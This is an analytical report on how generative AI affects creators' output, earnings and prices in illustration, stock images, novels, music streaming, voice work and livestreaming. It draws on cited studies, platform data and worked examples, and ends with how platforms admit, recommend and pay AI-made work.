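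The loss was uneven. The most prolific 1% of illustrators cut their uploads by about 15%, while the least productive half posted about 7% more, perhaps because some of them used AI as an assistant. Earlier studies found declines of 21% to 38%, but they followed prominent artists and so probably overstated the effect on everyone else.

Kim and colleagues also found a larger drop in posting among commercial illustrators (those who mostly posted links to places where they sold work) than among other illustrators, 14.3% compared with 9.4%. But the 14.3% is relative to commercial comic artists, who posted about 12% more after the launch than other comic artists did. Compared with non-commercial comic artists, commercial illustrators posted only about 4% less. Some of the gap may therefore have come from something that benefited people who sell comics.

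Some illustrators adapted. Those most exposed to AI used tags common on AI pictures less often and drew characters from more franchises. The data stop less than six months after the launch because Pixiv changed its rules on AI pictures soon afterwards, so the study can't show whether the artists who cut back eventually returned or gave up.

In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) found a drop about twice as large on one of the largest marketplaces for stock images, the ready-made pictures that companies and journalists license. In December 2022 the site announced that it would let artists sell AI images as long as they labelled them, but it kept AI out of images that feature real brands because of copyright worries. Goldberg and Lam could therefore compare searches such as "tennis ball", where AI images could appear, with searches for brands such as Starbucks, where they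 couldn't. They used 1,841 search terms, covering about 3.3 million images.

From the seventh month after the announcement, new images in the markets open to AI were up 119% relative to the branded ones. Human-made images were down 20%, and the number of artists supplying them was down 22%.

However, much of the decline came before the new policy took effect. Human-made images fell by about 14% in the six months after the site announced the policy, and AI images on the site can't explain most of that early fall. Some artists may have left because they expected to lose out, and some buyers may have started generating their own pictures elsewhere. The markets open to AI may also have been weakening for some other reason.

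The comparison could also exaggerate the effect if photographers moved from pictures of tennis balls to branded pictures, since their work would disappear from one side of the comparison and appear on the other. Goldberg and Lam tried to guard against this by giving more weight to the branded markets that least resembled the open ones, and got similar results.

### What happens to sales?

On the stock image site, total sales in the open markets rose by about 48% relative to the branded ones, while sales of human-made images fell by about 32%. Price cuts can't explain these changes, because the site charges the same for every picture and pays the artist 33% of the net price.

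Suppose a market had 100 sales before AI. With these estimates it would have about 148 afterwards, 68 of human-made images and 80 of AI ones. Of the 80 AI sales, 32 (about 40%) would have replaced sales of human-made images, and 48 would be new. We don't have this percentage for AI models on fan platforms. There is no good reason to assume it would also be 40%, since a fan's attachment to a creator is very different from a journalist's need for a picture.

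The artists who stayed also did worse. If 78% of artists remained and shared 68% of the sales, those who remained sold on average about 12% less. This estimate is rough because the researchers could see only whether an image had ever been bought, not how many times.

Buyers seem to have gained. Goldberg and Lam used software to measure how much the pictures in each market differed, and found that variety rose overall but fell slightly among human-made images. They also trained a model on older pictures to predict which images would sell. New images, including human-made ones, scored higher after AI arrived, which suggests that the artists who left were the weaker ones. In small niche markets, they found that production moved almost entirely to AI.

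Human-made images fell by about 17% in markets that mostly show people and by about 23% in other markets, although the difference is only weakly significant. The site requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears in a picture. A photographer can get one from a model, but it is less clear who should sign for a generated face that resembles a real person.

A study of a Chinese site where customers commission artists found a different result. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) studied what happened after a hack in October 2022 leaked NovelAI's image model, suddenly making it free to anyone in China who could install it. They compared commissions for anime characters with commissions for wallpapers, which the model couldn't make. They reported that average prices for anime characters fell 64%, while orders rose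 121% and revenue rose 56%.

Those figures can't all be ordinary percentages, because a 64% fall in price and a 121% rise in orders would cut revenue by 20%. They are consistent if they are changes in logarithms, which would mean that the price fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75%. The direction of each reported change is the same either way. Artists who had registered before the leak won 97% of the orders.

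That is good news for established artists as a group, but it isn't clear how many of them used the leaked model. Artists who refused to use it may have lost orders to those who used it. The growth also came mainly from cheap personal commissions, not commercial ones. Customers on this site ask for a particular character, which a stranger's ready-made AI picture can't easily supply. That may be why newcomers didn't take over as they did on Pixiv.

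### Does each human work earn less?

Even if human creators keep producing, a flood of AI work may dilute the market and reduce what each work earns. US judges have begun to consider this dilution in copyright cases about AI training. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for it in the market for novels in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*.

The study used a random sample of 14,419 self-published genre novels, about 60% of them romances, that came out on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. A major publisher provided daily sales figures up to June 2026. The researchers ran the full text of each book through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, and classed a book as having substantial AI text if the program flagged more than 25% of it. None of the books disclosed whether AI had written any of the text. The table covers each book's advance orders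 and its first 90 days on sale.

| | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI text | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Light AI text (up to 25%) | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Substantial AI text (over 25%) | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The average book with substantial AI text earned about half as much as the average book with none. But the share of all copies sold each quarter that came from books with substantial AI text rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in spring 2026. A few of these books did very well, and the most successful brought in $643,000 from about 80,000 copies.

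Chakrabarty and colleagues found that from the first quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, the number of titles in their sample that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew 8.9-fold. Average revenue per title therefore fell by about 54%, for example from $1,000 to $464.

This calculation is a poor measure of AI's effect because some of the growth is built into the sample. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so the first quarter has only new books, while later quarters also include all the books released in earlier quarters. Books usually sell best when they are new, so the average would fall as the sample aged, even if nothing in the market changed.

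An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose AI didn't exist and authors published 100 books every quarter, each earning $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every quarter after that. In the thirteenth quarter, the 100 new books would earn $100,000 and the 1,200 older ones $120,000, an average of about $169 per book. The number of selling titles would have grown 13-fold but revenue only 2.2-fold, so the average title would earn 83% less than at the start, even though no author was any worse off.

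Chakrabarty and colleagues ran a better test, which gave every book the same amount of time on sale. They compared books released in 2023 with books released in 2025, counting only advance orders and the first 90 days of sales. Revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven of eight. Including low-earning AI books could lower the overall average, but that can't explain the drop among books with no AI text.

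Other explanations are possible. The later group of books with no AI text leaves out authors who had taken up AI by 2025. If those authors had been among the better sellers, the group's average would fall even if no one earned less.

Some of the crowding came from human authors, who also published more. The researchers' catalogue grew 38.3-fold over 13 quarters, and about 63% of the books in it have no AI text. If nearly all the books in the first quarter were human-written, the average quarter had almost twice as many human-written books as the first.

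Fantasy and horror, which the researchers treated as one genre, were the exception. AI reached this genre last and spread least there, and revenue per book rose by 35% among books with no AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as a sign that the falls elsewhere weren't part of a general slump. The rise fits their account, but it comes from a single genre, and fantasy may have become more popular. They describe their comparisons as associations, not proof of cause. Their evidence is weaker than Pixiv's on whether AI caused the change, but it measures something much closer to what authors earn.

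Human authors' lead over AI books in share of sales was also 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres with more titles in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Subscribers can try an unknown book at no extra cost, so a weak AI novel has a better chance of finding readers. These genres differ in other ways too, so the subscription may not explain the smaller lead.

### What happens when creators share a royalty pool?

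In a shop, an author whose readers stay loyal loses nothing when somebody else's book sells. On a service with a royalty pool, she can. Music streaming works this way, and WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, notes that streaming services have only a finite pool of revenue for royalties. In its simplest form, the formula is:

payment = pool × own plays ÷ all plays

Real services run separate pools for different countries and types of subscription, and they usually pay a label or distributor rather than the musician, but the basic division is the same.

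Suppose a service divides $1,000,000 a month in proportion to plays, and listeners play 100 million tracks. A singer with 100,000 plays gets $1,000. Then AI tracks grow to 10% of all plays. If people listen to them instead of human music, she can expect to lose a tenth of her plays and get $900 for the remaining 90,000. If people listen to them in addition to what they played before, she keeps all 100,000 plays, but the total rises to about 111 million, so she again gets $900.

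With a fixed pool, human musicians as a group lose 10% even if no one stops listening to them. A survey of whether musicians had lost listeners to AI could therefore miss the loss completely.

The loss can disappear if the pool grows.

| Pool when AI has 10% of plays | Singer's payment |
|---|---|
| $1,000,000 (no growth) | $900 |
| $1,050,000 (5% growth) | $945 |
| $1,111,000 (11.1% growth) | $1,000 |
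| $1,200,000 (20% growth) | $1,080 |

She breaks even when the pool grows by about 11%. But if the new subscribers would have joined anyway, she would have received $1,111 without AI, so AI has still cost her $111. Growth makes up for the loss only if AI music attracted the extra money.

The same arithmetic applies to other creators who are paid from a pool, such as YouTubers who receive a share of Premium subscription revenue. It doesn't apply to a fan's subscription to one creator on OnlyFans, because that money doesn't enter a common pool.

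### How much are AI tracks taking from musicians?

Some AI performers have real audiences. The Velvet Sundown, a rock band that turned out to be a synthetic project, had more than a million monthly listeners on Spotify in July 2025. Xania Monet is an invented R&B singer. Telisha Jones writes the lyrics and directs the project, and AI creates much of the recorded performance, according to the music distributor RouteNote (2026). Monet had about 432,000 monthly listeners on Spotify in September 2026 and about 95 million plays in total. Billboard called Monet the first known AI artist to get enough radio play to enter one of its radio charts, as Lisa Respers France reported for CNN in *Xania Monet is the first AI-powered artist*.

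At an assumed $3 per thousand plays, 95 million plays would be worth around $285,000. That is good money for one project, but a tiny part of the billions Spotify pays out each year. Monet may have a larger effect on other singers in the same genre. A radio station has a fixed number of slots, so each time it plays Monet it can't play someone else. The pool formula doesn't include this loss.

Most AI music has no such audience. The French streaming service Deezer has published the most detailed figures, using its own detection software.

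| Date | AI tracks uploaded to Deezer per day | Share of daily uploads | Share of plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | about 20,000 | 18% | |
| November 2025 | over 50,000 | 34% | about 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% |
| April 2026 | nearly 75,000 | 44% | under 3% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

The figures for 2025 come from WIPO and Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025), and those for January 2026 come from Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. The law firm Venable (2026) cites the April upload figures, and Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) gives the share of plays that month. The October figures come from Deezer's announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). AI tracks first passed half of daily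 uploads in July, according to Belfiore's *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés par IA* (2026).

Between January and October, daily AI uploads rose by half, but their share of plays stayed within the same range. Michigan Public also reports that interest in AI music fell between May and November, according to a survey by the data company Luminate.

Even the 1–3% overstates how much people listen to AI tracks, because bots account for most of it. Deezer found that up to 85% of plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of plays across its whole catalogue. Fraudsters can upload tracks and have software play them to collect royalties. Playing one song a million times is easy to catch, but playing a thousand songs a thousand times each looks more like ordinary listening. AI makes it cheap to produce that many songs, which helps explain why platforms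 receive so many that almost nobody wants to hear.

Deezer doesn't pay for plays it identifies as fraudulent. At most 3 of every 100 plays are of AI tracks, and if 85% of those are fraudulent, 0.45 are left. Deezer pays for about 92 of the 100 plays after removing all the fraud it finds, so AI tracks receive about 0.5% of the money. A singer who would have earned $1,000 loses about $5. If the fraud software missed every fraudulent play of an AI track, she would lose about $30. The true loss is probably closer to $5, but the 85% is a maximum, and nobody can count the fraud Deezer doesn't detect.

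AI tracks can make up a large share of uploads but cause only a small loss of royalties for other creators. The royalty formula counts plays, so a million tracks that nobody plays take nothing from the pool.

Apple Music has a similar pattern. One of its executives said in April 2026 that AI made up more than a third of the tracks delivered to the service but less than 0.5% of listening, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*. The comparable listening figure for Deezer is 1–3%, but non-fraudulent plays of AI tracks there would be between 0.15% and 0.45% of the total, which roughly matches Apple's figure if Apple also leaves out fraudulent plays.

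More people have AI music in their libraries than realise it. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the survey itself, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. AI tracks could still make up a tiny share of plays, because a single one among several hundred songs is enough to place a listener in the 57%. People who switch services may also not be typical listeners.

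Comparing AI's share of uploads with its share of plays understates AI's effect, though, because uploads are all new while plays include decades of older music. If recent releases received a quarter of all plays, AI's 0.5% of paid plays would be about 2% of paid plays of recent music, the part of the market where a new musician has to find an audience. That is still far below AI's share of uploads, but it is four times the loss that an average across the whole catalogue suggests.

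Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so its figures show how AI music does when the service doesn't promote it. On Amazon, where the sampled novels didn't disclose AI text, books with a lot of it were 20% of titles and earned 11.3% of revenue. AI music might do better on a service that recommended it and didn't label it, though much of it exists only to attract bots, and people probably still wouldn't listen to that music.

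Forecasts for the music business are much gloomier than the current figures. Deezer's October announcement cites a study for CISAC, a global body of authors' societies, that puts nearly 25% of creators' revenue at risk by 2028, or as much as €4 billion. Deezer took part in that study. For all of the loss to come through royalty pools like Deezer's, AI's share of paid plays would have to rise about fifty-fold in two years, which seems unlikely while listeners' interest is flat or falling. Musicians could lose more, and sooner, in work such as background music for advertisements, where the client picks the track and the audience barely notices it.

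## What happens to prices, and will buyers pay more for a real person?

Software can narrate an audiobook for one or two percent of what a professional narrator charges. An AI livestream host saves much less, perhaps two thirds to three quarters of a human host's hourly pay. Most people say they would pay extra for something a person made, but in the best experiment with real money, buyers paid more for AI's work and didn't change their minds when they learned who had designed it.

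### What people and software charge

The human narration prices below come from *Voice Over Rates 2026* (2026), a list by Voice Crafters, which supplies voice actors. The list follows the September 2026 update of the GVAA guide, so these are suggested rates and clients may pay less.

ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, charges 8 cents per 1,000 characters of text. The DAISY Consortium, a non-profit that promotes accessible reading, puts a typical novel at 90,000 words, or 423,000 characters, in its *AI Text To Speech Cost Comparison*. Read at 150 words a minute, a novel of that length is ten hours of audio and would cost about $34, or $3.40 an hour. ElevenLabs estimates 8 cents a minute, or $4.80 an hour.

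For livestreams, the Chinese magazine article *曾经日入过万的网红职业，被月薪800的AI悄悄顶替* (新周刊, 2026) reports what part-time hosts in Hangzhou earn. Index.vn relays an AI price from the marketing company Accesstrade Vietnam. The figure for sponsored posts comes from *2026 CPM Benchmarks*, a blog post by the vendor Closey about the price of a thousand views.

| Unit | Human price | Source and date | AI price | Source and date |
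|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished hour of audiobook narration | $200–400 | Voice Crafters, December 2026 (vendor) | $3.40–4.80 | ElevenLabs, November 2026 (vendor) |
| Hour of livestream hosting | 100–150 yuan (about $15–22) | 新周刊, October 2026 | $5.40 | Index.vn, 2026 (vendor) |
| Voice for a 30-second social media ad, used for one month | $300–450 | Voice Crafters, December 2026 (vendor) | about $0.04 | ElevenLabs, November 2026 (vendor) |
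| Sponsored post, per thousand views | $15–120 | Closey, 2026 (vendor) | | |
| Month's fan subscription with messages | | | | |

The empty cells are the most relevant to personas with fans of their own. Creators on fan platforms set their own subscription prices and sell many messages separately, so there is no standard monthly price to compare.

The AI narration price doesn't include checking the result. A human narrator would charge $2,000 to $4,000 for the ten-hour novel, including editing. Voice Crafters puts outside editing and proofing at $75 to $185 an hour, so an author who hired someone at that rate to check the AI version would spend another $750 to $1,850. The software would then be 2% to 4% of the bill, and the saving would be much smaller than the table suggests, though many authors probably skip the checking.

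AI audio prices also vary widely, from $0.31 to $40 an hour depending on the tool, according to Oliff's *Generating Audio Content at Scale in 2026*, a post for the voice company Speechify.

The hosting comparison uses a Vietnamese price for AI and Chinese pay for humans. The difference is only about $10 to $17 an hour. A shop with a 10% profit margin would earn that back if a human host sold $100 to $170 more per hour than an AI host, and human hosts did outsell most AI hosts in the Tmall experiments. That seems easy in the evening, when many people are watching, but at four in the morning a shop may not sell even $100 of goods an hour. Accesstrade similarly expects people to host from 18:00 to 22:00 and AI to take the remaining hours and cheap everyday goods.

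### Why cheap production doesn't bring prices to zero

If many sellers offer the same thing, competition tends to push its price down towards the cost of making one more. For a synthetic voice or a chatbot's next message, that cost is close to zero. After NovelAI's image model leaked in China, the average price of commissioned anime characters fell by a reported 64%, or about 47% if that figure is a change in logarithms. But prices may not fall all the way to zero, because sellers have other costs and buyers don't regard all sellers as the same.

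One of those costs is finding an audience. An operator might spend $8 on advertising to win each subscriber and 50 cents on software to write the messages, with each subscriber staying for a month. The platform keeps 20% of what the subscriber pays, so the operator would have to charge about $10.60 to break even. Even if the software were free, the operator would have to charge $10. If more operators then advertise to the same fans, the $8 will probably rise.

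Platforms' shares also affect what human workers earn. Under one of Audible's arrangements, the narrator takes no fee but receives 25% of sales for seven years, the author receives 25% and Audible keeps half. An author can already hire a human narrator this way without paying up front. The narrator carries the risk, because a ten-hour book must bring in $8,000 in sales before she earns $2,000, the bottom of the guide's range.

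In advertising, the voice is often a small share of an ad's cost. Voice Crafters suggests $1,300 to $1,600 for an online ad with one to five million views. If advertising space costs $10 per thousand views, five million views cost $50,000, and the voice adds about 3%. Replacing the actor would lose the advertiser more than it saves if the AI version sells even 4% less. A small business buying 250,000 views would spend $2,500 on space and $600 to $800 on the voice, so it has a much stronger reason to use an AI voice.

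Known names are also scarce, whereas anyone can rent a stock synthetic voice, including a company's main competitor. A human voice actor can promise not to work for competitors, and Voice Crafters multiplies the basic rate by three to five for that promise in industries such as cars, insurance and banking. A famous host also has an audience that already trusts him, which is even harder to copy.

### The prediction that the middle will empty

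These forces could leave a market with a lot of cheap AI work, a few expensive people and not much in between. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, set out a mathematical version of this prediction. In their model, what a buyer gains from a purchase is:

gain = taste for quality × quality − price − cost of searching through AI content

Buyers differ in how much they value quality. A human creator's costs rise with the square of the work's quality, so excellent work costs far more to make than decent work. AI work is cheap to make at any quality up to a fixed limit, which AI can't exceed.

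An example with invented prices shows why creators of middling skill stop working by hand. Suppose AI can produce work of quality 65 out of 100, which sells for $30 and costs $2 to make, leaving a profit of $28. An illustrator who can reach 70 by hand sells her work for $35 but spends $15 worth of time on it, so she makes $20 and would earn more using AI. An illustrator who can reach 95 sells his for $80, spends $25 worth of time and makes $55, so he keeps working by hand. Work that is only slightly better than AI's is therefore not worth making by hand. In the model, the least skilled creators leave, those in the middle switch to AI, and only the most skilled still work by hand.

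Zhang and Zhang then simulated the market. The price of human work fell from 2.32 to 2.00 in the model's units, and the share of consumers buying it fell from 14.4% to 12.8%, so human creators' sales revenue fell by about 23%. AI work sold for 1.10 to another 35.4% of consumers, nearly all of whom had bought nothing before. Zhang and Zhang report that the average price fell by 72.3%, but their own prices and market shares imply a fall of about 42%.

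A longer simulation with 50 human creators had a harsher result. Almost all of them stopped working soon after AI arrived, and about 18%, or nine people, were working at the end. This isn't a forecast, because Zhang and Zhang searched for settings in which some people would still be working, and they assumed that AI's creative quality would be 65% of a human's and would improve slowly.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that AI's quality has a fixed limit. If the limit rises with each new model, the empty space moves up the market until it reaches the best human creators. Those creators would then need buyers who prefer a person even when the AI's work is as good.

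Popular human work might also survive even if AI work is no worse, because the extra cost is divided among many buyers. Human narration adds roughly $2,000 to $4,000 to the cost of a novel. With 10,000 listeners, that is 20 to 40 cents each before the platform takes its share, which a fairly small premium for a human narrator would cover. But with only 100 listeners it is $20 to $40 each, which very few people would pay.

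### Do pay figures show a shrinking middle?

Voice acting offers a rough test, because the GVAA guide lists suggested rates for many kinds of work. The table compares the guide as it stood in May 2024 with the September 2026 update that Voice Crafters uses.

| Non-union work | May 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobook, finished hour | $200–500 | $200–400 |
| Online course, finished hour | $1,500–3,300 | $1,500–2,000 |
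| Corporate narration, 1–2 minutes | $350–450 | $350–450 |
| Medical narration, 1–2 minutes | $400–500 | $400–600 |
| National TV advertisement, one year | $3,200–3,500 | $4,000–8,000 |

The top rates for long, routine narration fell, while rates for national television rose. In 2024 the guide suggested adding 10% to 20% when a client renewed an advertisement, but the newer advice is 10% to 15% a year for local and regional brands and 40% to 50% for national campaigns. These changes fit the prediction only loosely. The newer television rates include a session fee, which may account for some of the rise, and the suggested rate for online courses rose over the same period from 20–35 cents a word to 25–50 cents. A rate guide also doesn't measure how many actors get work at those rates.

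Mid-tier hosts in Chinese live selling are under pressure. 新周刊 reports that hosts in the middle and lower tiers in Hangzhou now average less than 20,000 yuan (about $3,000) a month. In some product categories, pay has fallen from 25,000–50,000 yuan to 15,000–20,000. One host, Xiao Le, had gone nearly two months without a proper booking. She said that part-timers earn half pay during a trial and that a shop will replace a host the day after one bad broadcast.

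The magazine doubts that AI is the only cause, and executives who spoke to the newspaper 证券时报 in January didn't mention AI at all. They blamed a growing number of hosts, stricter regulation and tougher competition. Earnings have also fallen for hosts well above the middle. A former actress told Varsity, a student magazine in Hong Kong, that her profit had fallen by at least 30%, to between 60,000 and 80,000 yuan per broadcast, because viewers were less willing to spend. If weak spending is hurting successful hosts as well as ordinary ones, falling pay in the middle isn't good evidence for Zhang and Zhang's model.

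The trend in influencers' pay is less clear. Hello Partner's *Once and for All, Did Creators Really Earn More in 2025?* cites a Digiday article, based on interviews with seven marketers, in which creators were doubling their rates, but it also reports that many mid-tier and long-established creators said their rates were falling. These accounts could both be true if only the top creators doubled their rates. According to Closey, the average price per thousand views on Aspire's marketplace fell 42% in a year, but that price can fall without any creator earning less. For example, if a brand pays $500 for a post that gets 10,000 views and then $500 for one that gets 17,200, the price per thousand views falls by 42%.

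Dulay, in *Influencer marketing in 2025*, wrote that average spending per collaboration on Collabstr was dipping, which he saw as a sign of a growing market. More deals with small creators would lower the average even if nobody took a pay cut. According to Net Influencer, the data come from 2024, when AI video was still too poor to have been the main cause of the dip.

### An experiment with real money

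Testing whether buyers want human work for its own sake requires varying only who made a product or what buyers know about it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) did this in *Creative destruction* with more than 1,600 simple computer games and 1,025 people in the United States.

In the first study, 296 people each designed three games. They started from a basic game similar to Tetris or Pong and gave an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions, testing the game between rounds. For the rival games, a language model wrote one set of instructions, the same coding agent carried them out, and nobody tested or improved the result. AI wrote the code in both cases, so the experiment compared human ideas with AI ideas.

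The participants then acted as buyers, and each named the most they would pay to play a new game for at least a minute instead of the basic version. A spinner picked a price between zero and $1, and the buyer paid it and played the new game only if it was below their maximum. This method encourages honest answers because buyers who name too high a figure risk paying more than the game is worth to them, and those who name too low a figure risk missing it at a price they would have accepted.

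On average, buyers would pay 47 cents for a game designed by AI and 37 cents for one designed by a person. The researchers then recruited 180 professional game developers, graphic designers and content creators to design games. A separate group of 549 buyers still preferred the AI's games, though by a smaller margin. The best human games didn't beat the best AI ones. Buyers also rated the AI's games as more creative.

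The human designers did not expect this result. Before they saw the AI's idea, amateurs expected their own games to sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals expected 17 cents more. Most changed their minds as soon as they read it. A voice actor or video maker who is just as overconfident might turn down a lower fee that turns out to be the best available.

Some buyers learned whether a person or an AI had designed each game. Across all the studies, AI's advantage was 6.0 cents when buyers knew and 6.8 cents when they didn't. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference. Buyers who weren't told who had designed the games couldn't guess, giving AI games a 59.3% chance of being human-designed and human games a 58.2% chance.

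The experiment is strong evidence against a large human premium for these games, but it doesn't rule out a small one. The difference between 6.8 and 6.0 cents has a p-value of 0.79, which implies a margin of error of about 6 cents either way. A human premium of 5 or 6 cents, around 15% of the price of a human-designed game, would still fit the data and would nearly cancel AI's advantage. The label was also an odd test of buyers' taste for human work because it described the human designer as having "worked with an AI", which might not have impressed buyers who care about human craft.

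### What one-minute games can't show about personas

Some work in the creator economy is a lot like a one-minute game. Someone who hears a phone menu, watches an explainer video or scrolls past a product clip doesn't know who made it and will probably never look for that person again. The experiment suggests that a "made by a human" notice won't raise prices much in these markets, and that human creators would have to compete on quality or cost.

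A subscriber who has exchanged messages with one creator for a year is paying partly for the same person to be there next month. The creator remembers his birthday, and he knows how her exams went. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that familiarity between a maker and a buyer might create a preference for human work where a label didn't, and that their results may not extend to superstar markets such as music and books.

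Familiarity doesn't necessarily favour humans, though. Fans of the AI character Neuro-sama have years of shared jokes with it, and Luo Yonghao's viewers bought from an AI copy of him. An AI persona that has been around long enough may earn the same loyalty as an established human streamer.

Testing whether fans will pay more to talk with a real person would take months. A creator who answers some messages herself and leaves others to software could label each kind truthfully and sell both at randomly varied prices. The difference between what her regular fans pay for the two kinds would directly measure the premium for human conversation.

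### What people say and what they pay

The studies that do find a human premium mostly measure opinions. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a person than for AI work. They didn't have to spend any money, and saying yes made them look supportive of artists. The figure also doesn't measure how much more they would pay, since someone willing to add a cent counts the same as someone willing to pay double.

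Even so, people may value human art more than human-designed games. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) analyses 542,208 guesses by 11,123 people about whether a person or AI made each of 50 pictures. Of these, 24 were well-regarded human works and 26 were made with image generators. The two that people most often named as their favourite were both AI-made, and even the people with the lowest opinion of AI art chose AI-made favourites. But people tended to love pictures they believed a human had made. The paper also reviews experiments in which telling people that a work is human-made raises their opinion of it.

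Buyers pay this premium for work they believe a person made, so an AI picture that passes as human can earn it too. The premium may be larger for art than for games because part of the pleasure of a painting is thinking about the person who painted it. Conlon and Schwardmann cite earlier research in which people preferred human over robotic labour more strongly for things they bought for symbolic reasons. An influencer's endorsement or a singer's love song may work the same way.

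People don't always pay more for what they like more. In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) had 117 people rate texts from four unnamed AI models and then bid for access to the models under the same honest-bidding method as the games experiment. People could tell the texts apart and had consistent tastes, but their ratings of a text's style didn't predict their bids. In the games experiment, ratings did predict what buyers would pay. Ratings are therefore some guide to prices, but they need checking against what people will pay. Karim's sample is also small enough that it could have missed a weak link.

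Music is a common example of buyers choosing humans, but streaming play counts can't show that anyone pays more for a human singer, because a subscriber pays the same each month whichever songs she plays. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative economy, argues that an "authenticity premium" explains why AI tracks get only 1% to 3% of plays. That low share may only show that most AI tracks are bad or that nobody has heard of them.

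*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues for systems that would prove a person did the work, and a price premium for human work would support its case. It cites Cara, a portfolio site for artists that bans AI images, as an early sign of a separate market for human work, but concedes that Cara isn't yet evidence of a lasting difference in price. No-AI clauses in influencer contracts also show that some brands want human work, but not that they pay more for it.

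The nearest figures for companionship come from *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), which asked people what they would pay each month for AI agents that help with different parts of life. The median was $8.99 for help at work and only $2 for mental health and emotional support, the lowest of any category. People may want a human for emotional support, or they may be used to getting it from free chatbots. The figures don't include a price for a human doing the same job. People who trusted AI more were more likely to pay something, but among those willing to pay, greater trust didn't go with larger amounts. Some of Fanvue's AI characters earn $10,000 or more a month, so a minority of fans evidently pay for artificial company even if the typical person would pay little.

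## How do platforms decide who is seen and paid?

Most large platforms allow synthetic personas, but over the past year several have begun to recommend them less or pay them less. YouTube announced in December 2026 that fully AI-generated music would no longer earn subscription money. Nobody seems to have measured how much these changes benefit human creators. The evidence on how creators react to a platform's choices is better. People posted less on one Chinese art site after it launched an AI image generator, and slightly more on another after it banned AI art.

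### Admission, recommendation and payment

A platform decides separately whether to admit a synthetic persona, how often to recommend it and whether to pay it. Fu, Ghose and Huang, in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, mention Cubebrush, a marketplace for artists, which admits AI work if the seller labels it but hides it from search and from its shop pages. OnlyFans refuses invented personas, so it never has to decide whether to recommend or pay them.

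On apps that choose the next video for the viewer, recommendations can matter more than the audience's tastes. Suppose YouTube recommends a creator's videos a million times a month and people watch one in five. At $2 per thousand views, her 200,000 views earn $400. Suppose YouTube then changes its system, and AI videos rise from 5% to 24% of all recommendations. The human share falls from 95% to 76%, a drop of a fifth. If all human creators lose the same proportion and people still watch one in five of her recommended videos, she gets 800,000 recommendations and earns $320.

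Viewers still watch 20% of the creator's videos that YouTube shows them. They may watch only 15% of the AI videos, which would mean they prefer hers. She has lost $80 a month anyway, and her statistics would show only that YouTube recommended her videos less.

A system designed to get the most views would normally stop recommending unpopular videos, but only after showing them to some people to test whether anyone likes them. Operators who upload hundreds of AI videos use up many of these trials, even if nearly all the videos fail. The video-software company Kapwing found in late 2025 that low-quality AI videos made up more than 20% of what YouTube showed to new viewers (reported in Dömös 2026, *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat*). The share is probably lower for established viewers, because YouTube already has data on what they like.

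### What the platforms have announced

The table shows how eight services treat fully AI-generated work. The YouTube entries draw on its payment rules and two accounts of its December announcement, the company's own (Diab 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*) and another by Mills (2026, *YouTube AI Music Policy Bars Full AI Track Payouts*). Mercante reported Instagram's plans, and the Deezer entries come from Wendel. The entries marked 2025 come from announcements Meta, TikTok and Spotify made that year, and the policies may have changed since.

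| Service | Admits it? | Recommends it? | Pays for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Yes | Says it will favour human-made music | Not from music subscriptions, and not on channels of templated AI videos |
| Meta | Yes | Instagram's head has promised better ranking for original posts | Facebook cuts off accounts that keep reposting other people's work (2025) |
| TikTok | Yes, with a label on realistic posts | Users can ask to see less of it (2025) | AI product videos can earn sales commission |
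| Twitch | Yes | No AI rule known | Yes, as with Neuro-sama's subscriptions |
| Douyin | Not as a fully AI livestream | No AI rule known | No AI rule known |
| Spotify | Yes, but not unauthorised copies of a voice | Yes, unless it classes the track as spam (2025) | Yes, if the track gets at least 1,000 plays a year |
| Deezer | Yes, with a label | No | Yes, except for fraudulent plays |
| Tidal | No | | |

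Platforms generally publish much less about how they rank posts than about how they admit creators to payment programmes. A creator can check whether YouTube has stopped paying her, but not whether a platform is keeping a promise to favour original posts.

YouTube's rules for video are more detailed than its rules for music. Since 16 July 2026, according to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026), they have listed three kinds of content that can lose a channel its income: videos that look mass-produced from a template, videos that exist mainly to shock or manipulate viewers, and AI personas that pose as experts on subjects such as health, law, finance or politics. The company describes this as a clarification of existing policy. Creators can still earn money from characters and stories they invent themselves and draw with AI. Reviewers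 can't check every video, so they may concentrate on a channel's main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, and the ones that account for most of its watch time. A channel that loses its income can apply again after 90 days, according to Metricool's *YouTube Clarifies Its AI Content Rules*.

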